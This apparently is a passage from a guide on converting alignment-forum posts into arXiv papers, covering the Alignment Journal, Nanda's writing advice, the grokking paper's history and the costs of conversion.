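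The journal's other new feature is a "reviewer abstract", now called a review summary. One of the reviewers writes it for potential readers, and it appears with the accepted paper. Riedel and MacKinlay tried this at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. For a paper by Abram Demski on decision theory, the reviewer Daniel Herrmann explained what was new, then warned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for novel mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic". Readers could not have learned this from the acceptance alone, and in a forum thread they might have had to read forty comments to find it.

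ODYSSEY also offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing the abstract. With two or three reviewers per paper, that came to about $850 a paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow. Authors and reviewers had little conflict over the abstracts. When the organisers described the trial, they had not yet paid anyone or asked the reviewers what they thought of the scheme. It is not yet clear whether paying reviewers gets better reviews, because the trial had no unpaid group for comparison and the conference's deadlines may explain why the first reports were prompt.

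Many forum authors won't be able to use the journal. Its editors want claims that would still matter if a particular model or dataset disappeared, such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. According to the Alignment Journal scope statement, they will reject without review any interpretability result that reports what was found in a model but makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. That would probably rule out the classifier study. The essay predicting that such classifiers will fail would need a strong technical or conceptual contribution to get further. If it had one, the journal could also provide the peer review that arXiv's computer-science section requires for position papers. The journal normally asks for a preprint first, but makes exceptions for kinds of paper that the repositories won't take.

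Hadfield-Menell is one of the eight senior editors of *The Alignment Journal*, alongside people who have published on the forums for years, such as Vanessa Kosoy. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal that it had opened to everyone on 22 October 2026, after an invitation-only period. At that point its website listed four papers under review and none published. Those four papers had three of the nine reviewers they needed.

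## Turning a forum post into an arXiv paper

In 2022 Jan Brauner, who posts on LessWrong as JanB, argued that many posts there and on the Alignment Forum could easily go on arXiv as well. Google Scholar would list them, as would newsletters and recommendation sites that follow arXiv. Any citations would show up in search results, which would bring more readers and then more citations. Brauner hoped that some new readers from outside the alignment community would offer useful criticism.

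He also wrote that most LessWrong posts should not be on arXiv. He thought submitting was most useful when the intended audience was wider than the forum's. Even then, arXiv may be the wrong place. He suggested that a magazine such as *MIT Technology Review* might publish one of his favourite posts, Ajeya Cotra's argument that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to AI takeover.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, agreed in the comments that the best forum work belonged on arXiv, but his rule of thumb was that a post that took less than 300 hours of work probably shouldn't go there. He said that moderators had told some professors they would probably reject papers at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project, and that a researcher's first project usually wouldn't be good enough.

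Hendrycks also advised listing technical deep-learning work under arXiv's categories for machine learning (cs.LG), computer vision (cs.CV) or language (cs.CL), and not only under artificial intelligence (cs.AI). He would put conceptual and philosophical pieces mainly under Computers and Society (cs.CY), although arXiv's 2025 rule on position papers now keeps many of those out until they have passed peer review. Another commenter, who had 28 papers on arXiv, advised against listing a paper in extra categories, because each category's moderators then check it.

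That commenter usually spent less than 15 minutes on a submission, and Brauner thought a first attempt could take under an hour. Both figures are for uploading a finished paper, which takes far less time than writing one.

### Nanda's order of work

Nanda published *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* in May 2025 for people with results to write up. His first step is to reduce the project to one to three specific claims that share a theme. Readers will remember only a few sentences of a paper, so the author should choose which ones. Forum posts often skip this step and describe what the author tried, in roughly the order it happened, including side results.

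Suppose the two researchers' post on their classifier reports nine findings. For the paper, they might keep only the finding that the classifier detects deceptive answers that look honest to anyone reading only the text. They also have to decide how strong a claim to make. One trustworthy example is enough to show that the classifier can do this, but they would need to test many models and datasets to show that it usually does.

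Next, each claim needs its most convincing experiments, ideally no more than three. A good experiment would come out differently if the claim were false. It also needs a fair baseline, which is where posts are often weakest. They tend to show that a method gets decent results, but a sceptical reader wants to know whether it beats what people would otherwise use. Nanda says that this fault is especially common in mechanistic interpretability, and that authors should work hard to make the rival method good. For the classifier, an obvious rival is a second language model that reads each answer and judges whether it is deceptive. If the second model works just as well with a carefully written prompt, the researchers need a different claim.

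Nanda recommends repeating the key experiments in a different way before writing anything, and showing randomly chosen examples alongside the best ones. In one of his own projects, he used mathematical reasoning to predict which algorithm a small network would learn, then found evidence that seemed to confirm it. Follow-up work showed that the network was doing something else.

The author then has to explain what is new. A forum post may link to the posts it answers but mention little of the academic literature, so an outside reader can't tell the author's contribution from standard technique. Nanda gives the example of his work on a network trained to play the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had read the state of the board from the network's activations with a nonlinear classifier. Nanda showed that a linear one was enough, and had to take care not to claim credit for the earlier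 work. He also considers careful replications and informative negative results new, but warns that many reviewers don't.

The writing starts only now, with the abstract, followed by a bullet-point outline of the introduction, an outline of the whole paper, draft figures and finally prose. Nanda asks for feedback at each stage, since a mentor can correct an outline much faster than eight dense pages. He suggests, half joking, spending equal time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else, because so many readers stop early. A post's opening summary rarely works as an abstract if it was written for people who know the forum's vocabulary. In Nanda's model abstract, the first sentence is uncontroversial and places the paper in its field, and the second states the problem. The next sentences give the contribution and the main evidence, preferably with a number, and the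 last one or two explain why the work matters.

A paper's limitations go in the discussion near the end. Many forum authors already disclose limitations quite well by noting at the top of a post how confident they are. A paper has to be more specific about what the experiments can't show. Nanda thinks better of a paper when it states its limitations, though he isn't sure whether stating them makes it easier or harder to publish.

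Nanda advises packaging a paper for a conference only at the end, because he thinks reviewers favour work that looks new and exciting and resist work that seems odd or challenges what they believe. An author who plans for reviewers from the start may pick a flashier and shakier project, while late packaging changes only the write-up and is easy to undo. For example, the two researchers might move a dull but useful replication to an appendix for the reviewers and restore it in the preprint. Nanda advises switching from research to writing about a month before the deadline.

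### How the grokking post became a paper

Nanda learned some of this from his own best-known post. In August 2022, Nanda and Lieberum posted *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. Grokking is a puzzling pattern in which a small neural network memorises its training examples, fails on unseen ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly starts getting them right. The post was a 43-minute read and came with a notebook of code and interactive graphics.

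Their network learned addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. Nanda worked out its method from the weights. The network represents the two numbers, a and b, as rotations around a circle and combines them using trigonometric identities. It then computes cos(w(a + b − c)) for each possible answer c, where w sets the size of each step around the circle. This value is largest when c is the right answer. The network adds the results for five values of w, which makes the right answer stand out more.

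Nanda tried Brauner's suggestion of making a PDF of the post, but arXiv rejected it, listing the content type as "Blog post". Hendrycks thought the formatting was largely to blame, since Thomas Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, apparently had a good impression of the analysis. Nanda was already paying someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, the typesetting system most ML researchers use, but arXiv rejected that version too, without giving a reason. He gave up for the time being and took the experience as evidence that getting a post onto arXiv wasn't easy.

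The work appeared on arXiv in January 2023, with three more authors, as *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). ICLR accepted it for an oral presentation and listed it as a "top 25% paper".

The paper described the same algorithm as the post, but its main argument was different. Nanda had said his most important claim was that grokking is closely related to phase changes, in which a network acquires an ability over a short stretch of training. He supported this with experiments on three other tasks, such as adding five-digit numbers. Those experiments are in an appendix of the paper, and the main text is about "progress measures", quantities that change gradually and reveal what a network is learning before its performance improves. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the new authors, suggested this framing.

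The paper has two main progress measures. For the first, the researchers remove everything from the network's output except the five frequencies that the rotation method uses, and measure how well it performs. For the second, they remove only those frequencies and measure how much worse the network does on the training examples. This drop in performance grows between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while ordinary test performance stays poor, so the network is already building the general method during the apparent plateau. Performance on new examples jumps only afterwards, as the network discards what it had memorised. Nanda was already discussing the second measure in the comments on the post, so the paper mostly made an existing result more prominent.

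New authors Lawrence Chan and Jess Smith also tested whether the findings held for other random starting points and architectures, and Chan checked how far the analysis held for other moduli and ways of discouraging memorisation. The paper also has a related-work section and a franker account of its limits. The measures took a lot of manual work, apply to one toy task, and can't predict when the sudden improvement will come. Daniel Filan raised that last problem on the podcast AXRP, and Nanda agreed. Nanda also said there that submitting the work had meant finding a narrative, and that the paper's narrative was less compelling than others but fitted academic "shibboleths" better.

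Later researchers have found the framing useful, regardless of what Nanda thought of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, treats grokking as the setting where researchers have most fully demonstrated progress measures, and cites the paper for this claim.

In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda was unsure whether academic publication had been worth it. He thought publication made the work more respectable and easier to cite, but probably accounted for less than half of its benefit to the field. Going viral on Twitter had done much more to make people aware of it. The writing, ideas and experiments had become much better, largely thanks to Chan, who also did almost all the work of conforming to academic conventions. A solo author can expect a slower conversion and perhaps a smaller improvement. Nanda's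 more recent remark that a good post needs little extra effort to become an arXiv paper is hard to reconcile with this history.

### What other conversions cost

David Manheim had an easier time with arXiv. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) is the best known of his three conversions. It builds on a forum post by Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that described four ways a measure can fail once people optimise for it. In MIRI's *New paper* (2018), Garrabrant credits Manheim with helping to write these up in more detail. Manheim also converted the final report of MTAIR, a project that mapped the arguments about risks from advanced AI, and Issa Rice's post on why people work on agent foundations, a theoretical branch of alignment. Steven Byrnes tried to convert his own book-length series on brain-like AI.

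| | Work before conversion | Cost of conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart's law | Well under 300 hours on the post itself | About 100 hours, shared among several people | On arXiv in 2018 |
| MTAIR report | 1,000 to 3,000 hours for the whole project | A few dozen hours of editing, for about $2,000 | On arXiv in 2022 |
| Agent foundations | Under 20 hours of writing | 89 hours for Rice, 20 to 60 for Manheim | On arXiv in 2022 |
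| Brain-like AI | A book-length series of posts | A hired helper, hours not given | Refused by arXiv, now on OSF, a general research repository |

Rice's 89 hours come from a log, but the other figures are estimates from memory, and Manheim raised his after seeing Rice's. Manheim put the combined total at about 150 hours, at least seven times what Rice spent writing the post. However, Rice had done most of the reading and thinking during the MTAIR project, so the 20 hours for the post leave out much of the research.

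That makes Hendrycks's 300-hour rule hard to apply. Rice's post falls far short of 300 hours if only writing time counts, but arXiv accepted the paper. The Goodhart post reaches 300 hours only if Manheim and Garrabrant count their earlier thinking and discussions. The rule may still be a sensible guide to which posts are worth turning into papers, but it doesn't predict arXiv's decisions very well.

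Karma is also a poor guide to what arXiv will accept. Manheim guessed that arXiv probably wouldn't object to any alignment post with more than about 25 points on the Alignment Forum, but arXiv twice rejected the grokking post, which now has 106. Yet arXiv accepted Manheim's own paper on "dynamic safety envelopes", which he later called poorly researched and wished he hadn't put there.

Looking like a paper seems to help, even if it isn't enough. The MTAIR report got onto arXiv without LaTeX and with screenshots for diagrams, and another commenter had no trouble submitting a Word document styled to resemble LaTeX. Byrnes's PDF had a single column, a casual tone and some funny pictures. He suspected that any of these, or the series' unusual mix of subjects, might have been the problem, but arXiv didn't give him a reason.

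Manheim thought that some of the 150 hours spent on Rice's paper were useful, because the additional writing, figures and citations improved it. He saw little value in adopting a more scholarly style or struggling with margins and diagrams in LaTeX. The paper got less attention than more technical work, but he was glad to have an authoritative reference for the arguments.

The hundred hours spent on the Goodhart paper had a more visible benefit, though it came slowly. Only seven of the 57 citations the paper had by 2022 came in its first year, and researchers still cite it, for example in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). A lack of citations after a year doesn't necessarily mean that the conversion failed.

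All these figures date from before AI models could do much of the work. By 2022 a LessWrong developer had nearly finished a tool for exporting posts as academic-looking PDFs but had shelved it, and Hendrycks doubted that arXiv would accept automatically exported posts. A current model can rewrite a post in LaTeX, redraw its diagrams and format its references in minutes, which should remove most of the work Manheim thought worthless. It can also write the code for extra runs like those Chan and Smith added. Nanda uses models to summarise research notes, search the literature and produce a rough first draft when he is stuck, but tells authors not to paste that draft into the paper.

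Nobody seems to have published a time log of an AI-assisted conversion to compare with Rice's. AI probably saves the least time where the author has to use judgement, in choosing the claims and deciding whether a baseline is fair. Checking the output also takes time, especially now that arXiv can suspend authors for a year over invented references. Someone converting a post today could measure much of this by logging hours under Manheim's headings: new writing, figures, citations, style and formatting.

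### What a paper leaves out

Even a good conversion loses things that other researchers would want to know. Nanda complains that the standard paper format rewards authors for being objective and defensible, when many of the most valuable insights from a project are neither. He would like to read about the steps needed to make a method work, the ways experiments went wrong, and the point the author misunderstood for months. He also wants hunches the author believes but can't fully defend, and tips for anyone repeating the work. The two researchers might have found that their classifier fails if they train it on answers of very different lengths. Knowing that could save the next team a week, but it doesn't fit naturally in a paper with one claim.

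Nanda suggests putting this material in a first appendix or a companion blog post, where authors can take as many liberties as they like. An appendix keeps everything in one citable document, but he admits that hardly anyone reads appendices except a paper's keenest fans. He regretted that his own explanation of why grokking happens went from the body of the post to Appendix E of the paper, though researchers who later proposed a different explanation cited that appendix specifically.

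A companion post also gives readers somewhere to reply. One commenter on the grokking post argued in detail that the sudden changes were a side effect of the training algorithm Nanda used. In January 2023 the commenter added a note explaining why the argument was wrong, and both the comment and the note are still there for anyone who has the same idea. Authors who already have a forum post can keep it as the companion and add a link to the paper at the top, as Nanda did.

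He doesn't claim to follow his own guide, especially not in blog posts. He writes in the guide's first footnote that he finds academic papers "pretty frustrating" to write and much prefers blog posts.
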